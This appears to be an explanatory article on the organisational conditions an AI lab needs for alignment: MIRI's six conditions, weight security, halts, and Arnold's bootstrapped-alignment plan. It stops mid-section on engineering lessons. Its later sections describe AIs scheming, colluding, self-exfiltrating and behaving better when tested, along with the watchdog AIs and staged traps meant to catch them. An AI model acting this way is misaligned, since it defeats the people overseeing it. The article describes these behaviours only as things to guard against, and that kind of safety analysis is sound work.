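# Operational adequacy: what an AI project needs besides alignment technique

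## What a project needs besides alignment technique

An AI project is operationally adequate if it meets the organisational conditions, beyond technical method, for successfully aligning transformative AI. The conditions include security against theft, secrecy and trust inside the project, leaders who take the danger seriously, real authority for safety staff, a sufficient lead over rivals, and willingness to stop. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In a December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) wrote that it would expect to find two factors behind any successfully aligned system, an "operationally adequate" project and a thorough technical understanding of how the system works. It added that it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

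### Alignment, transformative AI and model weights

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including in situations they never tested. Developers train a modern system on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can differ from what they wanted in ways that nobody notices until the system acts. With a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. The harm grows with what the system can do, so the writing on operational adequacy is mostly about systems far more powerful than a chatbot.

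Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called such systems transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he added that AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or if it could do all the scientific work behind some other technology of that importance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea. It means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, so a system that excelled at a few sciences but was bad at everything else could be transformative without being AGI. The definition of transformative AI is still very demanding, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy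 Means by “Transformative AI”*, later admitted that most people who encountered it misunderstood it.

The companies closest to building such a thing are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. A frontier lab's most valuable possession is a very large file of numbers, its model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model is a network of simple processing units and that a weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it has the model. Stolen weights carry the same two risks that the *Report* warns of when developers publish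 their weights on purpose: nobody can recall the model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards.

### Where a lab can stop

A lab builds a model in stages and can halt at any of them. A halt is any deliberate stop or delay for safety reasons. Work at the other stages may continue, so the term is vague unless the stage is specified.

Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. If a lab halts before pretraining, the more capable model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

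Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, as part of the refinement that developers call post-training. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results and weakens whatever led to bad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a lab can make a model much more dangerous after pretraining is over. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Such a pause stops the model from getting stronger, but the existing weights could still be stolen.

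The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The public doesn't see this stage, but it may be the most important one, since Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that labs will first use the most advanced systems internally, above all for AI research. The systems employees use also differ from those customers get. According to Kwon and Casper, labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read the company's code or start training runs.

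Release to customers or the public is the last stage. In August 2026 OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Delaying a release keeps a model away from customers who would abuse it, but it doesn't prevent theft or stop the model from misbehaving while the lab's own staff are using it.

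In practice the stages overlap, and a lab may be retraining one version of a model while its engineers work with another.

### One lab, four failures

Suppose a lab is close to transformative AI and its researchers have an alignment method that works. The method takes six months of extra training and testing, and nobody should give the model important work until that is over. The nearest rival is nine months behind. If technique were all that mattered, the lab would succeed with three months to spare.

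In the second month, a foreign intelligence service gets into the lab's network and copies the weights. The service does not know about the lab's alignment method, or does not think it necessary, and puts the half-finished model to work at once. The method was sound, but it protected nobody because the lab lacked operational security (opsec), the protection of code, weights and key ideas against theft by outsiders or insiders.

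A project also needs closure, the ability to keep its ideas, code and results from leaving it, or from leaving the part of it that needs them. Secrets can get out even if nobody breaks in. Suppose a researcher has dinner with an old colleague who now works for a rival, and explains the one training idea that made the model possible. Perhaps he believes that science should be open, or perhaps he is just proud of the idea. No file leaves the building, but the rival is now two months behind instead of nine. Encryption and guards do little to prevent this. The leak would have been less likely if fewer people had known the idea and all of them had agreed on why it was secret.

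Suppose instead that the lab keeps its secrets, but in the fourth month the head of safety finds that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. (This is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.) She asks the lab to stop using the model internally. The chief executive hears her out, decides the evidence is weak and carries on. She can argue or resign, but she can't stop the use herself because she has no binding decision right. A decision right is the recognised power to approve, delay or stop a training run, internal use or release, and it is binding if the people it constrains cannot set it aside on their own.

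In the last version, nobody disputes the evidence, and management accepts that the method needs two more months. Management releases the model anyway because the rival has announced a launch and a large customer is waiting. The managers understand the danger, but the project lacks willingness to halt. That willingness is half of what MIRI meant by trustworthy command, which is legal and practical control of the project by people who understand the danger and will act on it.

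The same alignment method worked in every version, so a more reliable one would not have changed any of the endings. A faster method might have, because finishing in two weeks would have left much less time for a theft, a leak or a loss of nerve.

### What the term does not cover

Operational adequacy is a separate question from how hard alignment is, though people easily confuse the two. MIRI rightly kept them apart in 2017, since a lab could be secure, patient and sensibly led and still fail because nobody knew how to align the system it was building.

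The two questions do affect each other. If alignment needed almost no extra time, a project could manage with a short lead, and a stolen model might well be aligned already. The harder alignment is, the more the organisation has to withstand while the work goes on. This helps explain why the most demanding organisational standards come from people who expect the technical problem to be very hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a fuller account of the conditions in November 2017, published as Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. In it he asks that everyone on a project expect alignment to be "terrifically difficult and terribly dangerous".

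His list also somewhat blurs the line between technical and organisational conditions. One condition is that somebody on the project can invent deep new alignment measures, which takes technical talent. But he adds that this person must be in technical control, or have practically unlimited influence inside the organisation. That requirement is organisational, since a lab could employ the right person and ignore her.

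A lab can be a good company without being operationally adequate. It can ship on schedule, treat its staff well, publish honest research and sincerely want the best for humanity, and still have no hope of keeping out a determined intelligence service. Some good business practices would even make a project less adequate. Most software firms are right to release early and repair later, because their mistakes do little damage, but that habit would be fatal in a project that might not recover from its first serious mistake. Closure requires secrecy, so a secretive and rather unpleasant employer might do better on it than a friendly one.

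### Why the conditions depend on each other

A lab that met all the conditions except one would still not be close to safe, because failing one can cancel the benefit of the others. In the hypothetical lab, caution takes six months, and the lab can wait that long only because it is nine months ahead. After the dinner, its lead is two months. Management may still be willing to wait, but if it waits the full six months, the rival finishes four months before it, possibly with no alignment method at all. The delay for safety has to be shorter than the lead unless the rivals slow down too. Theft can shrink the lead in the same way without anybody noticing, and the lab then goes on planning around a lead it no longer has.

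Yudkowsky argued for strict secrecy because he expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI before it could align the system well enough for the one task that mattered, keeping anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety features and run the system at full power. If only the key ideas leaked, he thought, a careless competitor could build an unaligned version with a tenth of the labour. Both figures are guesses, and nothing since 2017 has tested them directly.

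The leads that labs have in 2026 look small compared with a year. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. Amodei called his own company's six-week delay substantial given these short leads. One purpose of the delay was to improve the protection of the model weights, so Anthropic was giving up part of its lead to make it harder for others to erase the rest by stealing the weights.

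Rivals can also gain time by agreement, without any of them needing to be far ahead. By August 2026, all the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A fast pace of development ordinarily pushes companies the other way, to put speed before risk management, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes.

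Some of the conditions also conflict. Tighter closure makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a project's leaders deserve trust. Amodei proposes addressing this with embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose access inside the lab is comparable to an employee's. This helps with oversight, but each evaluator is one more person who knows the project's secrets.

### Who uses the idea, and which cases test it

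Yudkowsky's document began as a reply to an AI researcher who asked him what a good project would look like. People who work at the labs, or are considering it, still have that question. AI governance researchers study individual conditions, such as control over internal use, which Stix and colleagues examine. Outside assessors grade the companies on their security and readiness to stop.

The labs have written parts of the idea into their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. These policies can apply well before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards during development too.

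Legislators have started to address companies' internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, both cover it explicitly, though neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties apply. A federal bill from the same year would have given regulators enforcement powers only once a company released a system externally.

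The cases that follow run from the criteria of 2017 to the training delays of November 2026. Some are written standards for one or more of the conditions. Others are incidents in which a condition came under strain and enough became public for outsiders to judge what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore take up most of the space, and the selection leans towards public disputes and companies that publish. Kwon and Casper point out that governments cannot reliably find out which systems a company uses internally, or whether it follows its own safety rules when using them. There may also be no record of cases where a safety lead asked for a delay and quietly got it.

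## The six conditions MIRI set out in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky used to complain that there was "no good guy group in AGI", meaning that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join, or even one that was close to joinable. When an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like, he listed six things: trustworthy command, closure, opsec, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset, and enough resources to stay ahead. The researcher also asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like. Yudkowsky usually just called a project adequate or inadequate, but he wrote out grades for each condition.

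MIRI kept the document private for four and a half years. It named the conditions in a single sentence of its December 2017 fundraising post and promised to say more later. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing. In 2022 he proposed releasing the draft almost unedited. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that it included reminders of its date throughout.

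Bensinger explained the timing in the comments. MIRI had become less sure of the best path and had come to value candid discussion more. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also had more time for such discussion, because they felt that their own alignment research had failed and had stopped concentrating on it. When the document came out, Yudkowsky no longer expected any project to succeed.

### Where an adequate project stood in MIRI's strategy

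In the 2017 fundraising post, MIRI reasoned backwards. It started from a good long-run future and kept asking what would most likely have had to happen just before. Read from the end, the chain goes like this:

1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to work out, without hurry, what such a future would be.
3. Before that, the "acute risk period" ends. This is the time when somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI.
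4. Some new technology ends it.
5. An AGI that carries out particular tasks, rather than pursuing goals of its own, helps to develop that technology.
6. Developers align this AGI and give it only the capabilities that the job requires.
7. An operationally adequate project has a technological edge, and its developers understand in detail how their system solves problems.
8. Before all this, leading researchers have steered towards designs that are relatively easy to understand and align.

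At least two readers mistook the chain for MIRI's own plan. Bensinger replied that MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and that the chain described what it would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI's research was meant to help with the choice of designs. "Minimal aligned AGI" meant an AGI with the fewest capabilities and as much safety engineering as its developers could manage, but other readers thought it gave permission to do the minimum of alignment work.

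The chain explains why some of the levels look excessive for a company that sells software. Yudkowsky was describing a project capable of ending the acute risk period, which is a much bigger job than releasing a product safely.

### The six conditions and their levels

| Condition | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent | One of Yudkowsky's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the very idea of alignment holds power over the project | A contract gives control of the technology to the researchers who understand alignment, not to the board | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands the danger | No local authority could step in and undo the safety measures | Below token: a board that Elon Musk could sway, since in 2015 he apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI |
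| Closure | Staff can keep results secret, at some personal cost | A closed group works inside the project with its leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | None given | Token: a colleague objects that somebody else will publish the idea in six months anyway |
| Opsec | Strangers can't wander through the building | The project encrypts its files and has staff sign confidentiality agreements | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort | Military-grade security | Adequate: the code runs in a guarded server room with no network connection, not on Amazon's cloud |
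| Common good commitment | Leaders say vaguely nice things and do not openly wish to be dictators | Leaders openly favour kindness and a good long-run future | Leaders have an explicit long-run goal for humanity's benefit and the humility to hold back | None given | Improving: the project would release a cancer cure if it had one and could do so |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly see that AI will not automatically obey them, and they hire technical staff to work on it | The safety research is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect some extra effort | A technical lead who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence | None given | Below token: the only safety staff are "ethicists" who discuss trolley problems |
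| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project can reach an unusual goal a year before the field, unless the leader tries too | A two-year lead that rivals could not obviously close | One project that much of the field regards as the one to join | Token: OpenAI in 2017, had it been adequate on everything else |

Boards normally control managers, but under trustworthy command the technical leaders need protection from the board. At the adequate level, they have a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly decides to open-source the AI, and the board doesn't object to their having it. Bensinger later described the condition more generally as one where leaders without technical roles can't interfere if the technical leadership has to delete the code or abort the project. In effect, the technical leaders have a binding right to stop the project. This would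 protect a project from a reckless board but not from a reckless technical leader, for which Yudkowsky's only remedy is choosing the right person.

The levels of closure differ largely in how much secrecy harms the person who practises it. A researcher at a token project can decline to publish, but colleagues will suspect him of arrogance. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that researchers have an incentive to publish because it earns them pay and status, but that each publication uses up some of the time left before AGI arrives. He wanted DeepMind to let people withhold results and still win promotion. He also thought secrecy had to start early. If a lab waits until its system is obviously about to become AGI, almost everything a rival needs is already public, and the rival may be only three months of work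 away.

MIRI followed some of this advice itself. A MIRI staff member has confirmed that the organization made its research closed by default years ago because it feared speeding up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

On opsec, Yudkowsky did not recommend going beyond the adequate level. Military-grade protection would have to come from a body with military force, and he doubted that any such body would also have trustworthy command and care about the common good. He thought that even trying to get it would probably backfire. (RAND, a research organisation, has since published a finer scale of security levels for model weights.)

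The adequate level of common good commitment requires much more than decency. Leaders need a long-run goal like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should eventually act on what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. In the short run, they must resist acting on every idea that seems good to them and make it their priority to avoid causing a catastrophe.

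Yudkowsky is slightly inconsistent about resources. In his summary he asks for a lead of a year or more over less cautious projects, but he sets the adequate level at two years. He also describes a fifth level, which he labels unrealistic, where one global project can spend ten extra years on alignment.

### The year in which a stolen copy would be enough

The levels of closure and opsec are strict because Yudkowsky forecasts a critical period of at least a year in which the project has an AGI that it can't yet align, but that anyone with a copy could make lethal.

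A thief could therefore cause a disaster without great skill or bad intentions. The original builders would have learned, through long argument, why they must not increase the system's power. The thief's superiors would have to reach the same conclusion quickly and by themselves, while wondering what other governments were doing with their copies. Yudkowsky expected at least one government to get it wrong.

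The more organisations hold the code, the less likely it is that all of them will leave it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so and decides independently. The chance that all of them hold back is then about 59 per cent with five organisations and about 35 per cent with ten. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because each holder would fear the others, and fear makes restraint less likely. In the 2021 chat Yudkowsky imagined that China, Russia and France all steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly leave it alone, but France passes it to three companies, and everybody dies. He added that the builders might cause the disaster themselves by rushing to finish before an expected theft.

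Leaking a project's ideas eventually has the same result as leaking its code, because it saves a careless competitor most of the work. Yudkowsky therefore defined opsec to cover any information that would let somebody recreate the code within about a year.

Yudkowsky explicitly ties only closure and opsec to the one-year premise, but two other conditions also depend on it. A project that has to wait a year needs a year's lead over its rivals. Trustworthy command also matters more, because a board that open-sourced the code during that year would put it in other people's hands, just as a theft would. Alignment mindset depends much less on the premise, because a project would need people who could foresee its mistakes even if it had no rivals and no secrets.

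If the dangerous period lasted a month instead, the lead could be much shorter. A leaked idea would also matter less, because a rival would probably need more than a month to turn it into a working system. The code would still need almost as much protection, since a thief could run it the same day. A safeguard that nobody could remove from a stolen copy would do more to weaken the case for strict opsec.

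Yudkowsky's later remarks suggest why he expected alignment to take so long. In *AGI Ruin*, his follow-up to the 2017 document, he guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A real project has no such textbook and would have to discover the methods as it went along, so on this view it would need a good deal longer. This reasoning depends on how hard alignment is, and people who expect it to be easier have little reason to accept the estimate of a year.

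### One veto over every use of AGI

Common good commitment rests on a different forecast. Yudkowsky expected the first aligned AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence, because its builders would have sacrificed a lot of capability to keep it understandable. They would barely be able to operate it safely. It would be unable to defend the world against an unrestricted superintelligence, so somebody would have to prevent anyone from creating one.

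That would mean watching every other AGI project extremely closely. Yudkowsky thought this monitoring would be so burdensome that if the operators approved of some new use of AGI, running it on their own machine would be simpler and safer. Even if other groups did get AGI, a central authority would have to supervise them and be able to stop them. Either way, one command structure could veto any use of AGI.

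If that is right, the private opinions of a few managers could determine the distant future. Yudkowsky's example is a universe in which 99.9 per cent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth decided that emulations, minds copied into computers, were not real people. He considered this outcome plausibly much worse than extinction. He also rejected the argument that a democratic vote would make such a decision legitimate, since almost none of the beings it affected could have voted.

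The single-veto premise is much easier to give up than the one-year premise. If several companies and governments end up with AGI and can check one another, the views of any one lab's leaders on uploaded minds matter less, but their honesty and their ability to keep their code from being stolen still matter a great deal. A reader can therefore reject most of Yudkowsky's cosmic requirements and keep his security requirements.

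### Mergers, and the hardest condition to acquire

When two projects merge, the combined project takes the weaker of their two levels on each condition. If a lab where everyone accepts secrecy joins one where only a small group does, the result is a secretive group inside an open organisation. If one lab screens its staff thoroughly and the other only has them sign agreements, the merged lab has unscreened staff.

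Yudkowsky says that similar remarks apply to the other conditions, but resources must be an exception. Two labs together have more researchers and computers than either had alone, and he names a merger with DeepMind as one way to get an adequate lead. So a merger can increase resources while weakening almost everything else. A project that cares about the other five conditions may do better to recruit the right people from a large organisation than to join it.

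Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest condition to get, and that more money would not help much. He contrasts it with "ordinary paranoia". A manager with ordinary paranoia expects trouble and guards against the failures he can think of. Someone with what Yudkowsky calls security mindset wants an account of why the system is safe against failures that nobody has thought of, and keeps checking that account's assumptions.

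People who lack alignment mindset can't easily recognise it in others. Yudkowsky calls this Graham's Design Paradox, after the programmer Paul Graham, who noticed that a manager without taste in design cannot tell which designers are good. Similarly, to an executive hiring for alignment mindset, a useful pessimist may sound the same as a smooth speaker who makes empty statements about risk. A newly persuaded billionaire or government will therefore, by default, start one more project that lacks alignment mindset.

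Yudkowsky had no written test for this condition. He said that meeting it essentially required trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out a project under Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He suggested that anyone who needed new candidates ask brilliant computer security researchers before machine learning researchers.

He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but a standard that only its author and two acquaintances might meet is nearly useless to an outsider. An inspector can check for guards in the server room or read the contract that limits the board, but would have to take somebody's word for a technical lead's depth of thought.

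### DeepMind and OpenAI as they looked in 2017

Yudkowsky's verdicts on particular labs are history now. They describe two organisations as one outsider saw them in 2017, before Anthropic existed.

He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for an adequate lead, because of its researchers and the tools it had not shared. If it also closed its research within a silo, secured it, put the silo under trustworthy command and somehow gained alignment mindset there, he guessed it might become possible to save the Earth. Even then, the odds would only begin to rise from the flat bottom of an S-shaped curve, where most improvements barely change them.

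He thought OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind on several conditions. Its safety research was significantly better, but he considered none of it applicable to serious AGI. Both labs were at the bottom on alignment mindset and had a long way to go on the common good. If he had had a great deal of money, he would have taken the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening and founded a new organisation around them.

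By 2022 MIRI's opinion of AGI projects had not improved. Bensinger commented that none was anywhere near adequate on all six conditions, and that he did not believe an adequate one could plausibly exist in secret. He thought the people running such a project would usually want to say so, so that good researchers would know where to go.

### What readers objected to

Several readers of Yudkowsky's document disputed the idea that secrecy could be both tight and safe. One commenter, CronoDAS, warned that tight secrecy produces groupthink, and that each extra person who understands a project might point out that it is about to do something stupid. Another, Ofer, noted that researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor, however good the closure and operational security are. The only safeguards against this in Yudkowsky's levels are hiring people who agree with the secrecy and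 telling each of them as little as possible.

A commenter called lc wrote that government clearances mainly filter out likely spies and don't prove that somebody can keep a secret. He said a lab could test that directly by offering an employee a bonus for extracting confidential information from another team, then seeing whether the team reports him. He also doubted Yudkowsky's remark that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, could match a strong research lab if it joined the race. Its leaders can tell whether a phone tap works, but a weak machine learning researcher could probably fool them for years, which is the same Design Paradox that a billionaire faces.

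The longest dispute was about what an adequate project would do. Mitchell_Porter, another commenter, asked how anyone could keep the whole world from building unsafe AGI. Yudkowsky replied that a project could use an aligned AGI to melt every computing cluster with more than four GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He meant this as a stand-in, not a plan, because he thought any act powerful enough to work would be politically unthinkable, and he could disown this one.

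Porter thought this amounted to taking over the world and installing a benevolent interim regime. He doubted the regime would be stable, because its rulers would be strongly tempted to use AGI for other purposes and because people can compute without GPUs. He hoped researchers would instead finish the theory of CEV before AGI arrived and publish it widely, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do.

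Bensinger disliked the comparison with conquest. He argued that everyone would die if nobody intervened, and that whoever did intervene would gain little more than anyone else. A rush to CEV, he argued, would take just as much control over humanity's future while leaving less time to choose a direction. The intervention would only give humanity the option of waiting. He admitted that it carried serious risks and moral hazards.

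Bensinger and Yudkowsky had the better case on the difficulty of CEV. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that CEV might be easier than a limited task, because "what an agent wants" may have a simpler mathematical description than "no undesirable side effects". But Porter knew of only one blueprint he found really promising, and he saw nobody working to refine it, so it would have been rash to count on a finished theory before AGI.

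Porter was right about the power, though. Almost every safeguard in the six conditions is internal to the project. People subject to the project's veto could not inspect the project or replace its leaders, and would have to trust those leaders to be as humble as they claimed.

### From an adequate project to an enforced halt

MIRI has since moved its main hope from a well-run project to an agreement between governments. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky was still sceptical of this kind of approach. When a participant suggested slowing AI down through public fear, he asked what purpose a delay of three months or two years would serve. He expected officials to use the fear to argue for a government project, which he considered much more hopeless than DeepMind.

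In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it had changed course during 2023 and that its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the technology far better. If governments lacked the will for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) states that the halt would have to last a very long time.

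MIRI gave two reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than it had predicted. At a US Senate forum, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

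MIRI's governance researchers then worked out what governments would have to do. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compared four scenarios and favoured building the off switch first and halting later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, and runs above 10²² would need inspectors' approval. Countries would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, into monitored facilities. As a last resort, they could use cyber or military force against a site developing superintelligence.

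Like Yudkowsky's idea of melting GPUs, the draft targets large clusters, but it would give treaty inspectors the work that he had wanted an aligned AGI to do. The draft also applies some of the 2017 conditions to whole countries. Its restrictions on dangerous research resemble closure, and the monitored sites would have common security standards. A central veto would remain, but the American and Chinese governments would hold it. In 2017 Yudkowsky had named even the United Nations Security Council as an example of a command not committed to the common good.

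Under such a treaty, it would matter much less whether any single lab was adequate, because no lab could legally build the system the six conditions were written for. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judged that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

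## Running a lab during the critical period: the bootstrapping plan of 2023

No such treaty exists, so the labs must get through the critical period by themselves. Several of them hope that AI will do much of the work, with a weak system helping to align a stronger one, which then helps to align the next. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, asked what sort of organisation could carry this out. Arnold, who helps to run the web forum LessWrong, broke the plan into four steps:

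1. Build a weak AI that helps researchers work out how to align a stronger one.
2. Raise the AI's power gradually, contain each version with a collection of techniques, and use it for more alignment research.
3. Run an organisation that really does use those techniques every time, and that pauses if the next version would be too dangerous.
4. Arrive at a powerful aligned AGI and do something useful with it.

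People argued a lot about the first two steps but usually left the third unstated. Arnold assumed the techniques worked and wrote about that third step.

He took most of the details from a 2022 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, and thought OpenAI's alignment plan was broadly similar. In the plan, some AIs act as research assistants, others study how the assistants work, and watchdog AIs report any sign of deception or long-term planning, including in each other. The lab also stages opportunities for the AIs to misbehave. In Arnold's half-joking example, the AI learns that its captor has turned his back, that there is a gun on the table, and that the television has just flashed the signal for the robot uprising.

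The plan was still current in 2026. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticises a version in which a lab builds agents to write code, run experiments and design safety tests, and the lab confirms that the agents are not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

### Being ready to stop

Each time the lab is about to make a system stronger, its decision-makers have to ask whether the next version is safe to run. Arnold wanted them to ask specifically whether it could copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources, collude with other AIs, push the world slowly towards goals that are easy to measure but that nobody really wants, or simulate conscious beings who suffer. Any one of these would be enough for a disaster, so they have to consider each one separately.

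Somebody must regard these questions as their job, and an indefinite pause must be a real possibility every time they come up. Arnold argued that everyone with power in the lab, including the engineers whose ideas a competitor would want, should see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. If they don't, he thought, the plan amounts to building AGI and causing a catastrophe.

He gave several reasons to expect trouble. Careful work is slow and annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. Some of them will have a point, because engineers have seen many security procedures that protect nothing. A lab therefore needs precautions that its own staff have good reason to believe in. It also has to notice the danger in time, which is hard when noticing means abandoning a major plan.

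The pause is a management problem. Arnold had found it hard to think while people sat around waiting for him to direct them. If a manager tells a hundred researchers to find something useful to do, some may go on making the model more capable. If he finds tasks for them himself, he loses time he needs for the dangerous model. If the researchers don't know what a pause will mean for them, they will fear for their jobs, and the manager may put off the awkward conversation. Researchers who disagree with a pause can also resign and continue the work elsewhere.

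Even a careful alignment team can't do this alone, because the product and research teams may go ahead without it. Arnold guessed that lab managers ranked organisational adequacy in their top seven priorities, and he thought it had to be in the top three. He argued that an organisation can't pursue many top priorities at once and that changing a culture takes constant attention from somebody with the chief executive's clear backing. He admitted that he couldn't prove the number, which he based on a decade of trying to change cultures and seeing how hard it was.

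### Hospitals and aircraft carriers

A high-reliability organisation does complicated and dangerous work but has remarkably few serious failures. According to Arnold's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, the original research examined a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control company and a nuclear aircraft carrier. The carrier impressed him most because it combines a nuclear plant with an airport and is crewed by 18-year-olds with six months of training.

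These organisations take small anomalies seriously. Staff report near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, and each report goes to the whole organisation in the hope that someone with the right expertise will see it. The people operating the equipment have authority to act, and managers are always within reach. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry lists near-miss investigation, failure analysis and estimates of how likely each accident is among the standard tools of his field.

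Hospitals have tried to learn from such places. In 2007 some healthcare organisations decided they were accidentally killing too many patients, and twelve years later they claimed to have greatly reduced their error rate. Arnold wasn't sure he believed them. His main evidence was a graph from Genesis Health System, an Iowa provider that serves five hospitals. On an optimistic reading, it shows the "Serious Safety Event Rate" falling during eight years of comprehensive changes to management and culture. Arnold said he didn't know what the rate measured, because the report was vague.

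A lab that needed as long would finish in 2031 if it began in March 2023, and in late 2034 if it began in late 2026. Arnold knew people who expected AGI sooner than that, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had given even odds of AGI by 2030. Hospitals also have an easier task, because everyone can see when a patient has died and nobody on the staff wants it to happen. Still, nobody can infer from one provider's graph how quickly an AI company could change. A small company might change faster, and Arnold advised founders to stay small until they had a good safety culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew.

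Arnold thought biology labs might be a closer comparison. Someone who had worked in one told him that staff did as little safety work as they could get away with, while leaders argued for the least demanding safety category available. AI labs seemed to him far below even that standard.

Copying the habits of a carrier or a hospital could also make things worse. A commenter on *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* thought that wherever a company imports expensive practices that don't suit its work, the most likely result is normalisation of deviance, in which people break a rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it becomes the custom. Checklists help pilots and surgeons because others understand those jobs well enough to write the list, but nobody understands AI research that well. The commenter thought reporting mistakes without fear of punishment was one of the few practices worth copying.

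### What engineers can teach an AGI project

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" by adopting safety practices common in other branches of engineering. He later called for hundreds of pages of specifications describing how an AI should behave and how much error was acceptable. AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this was impossible for AGI in one sense and indispensable in another. Byrnes had spent about six years at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument that had to work inside the sun's corona.

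Engineers of this sort first specify exactly what the device must do and the conditions it will operate in. They then build a model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts, including what will happen if a part fails. They shake, heat, freeze and irradiate the device and compare the measurements with the model's predictions. An unexpected measurement can worry them even if the device passes the test, because the model may have left something out.

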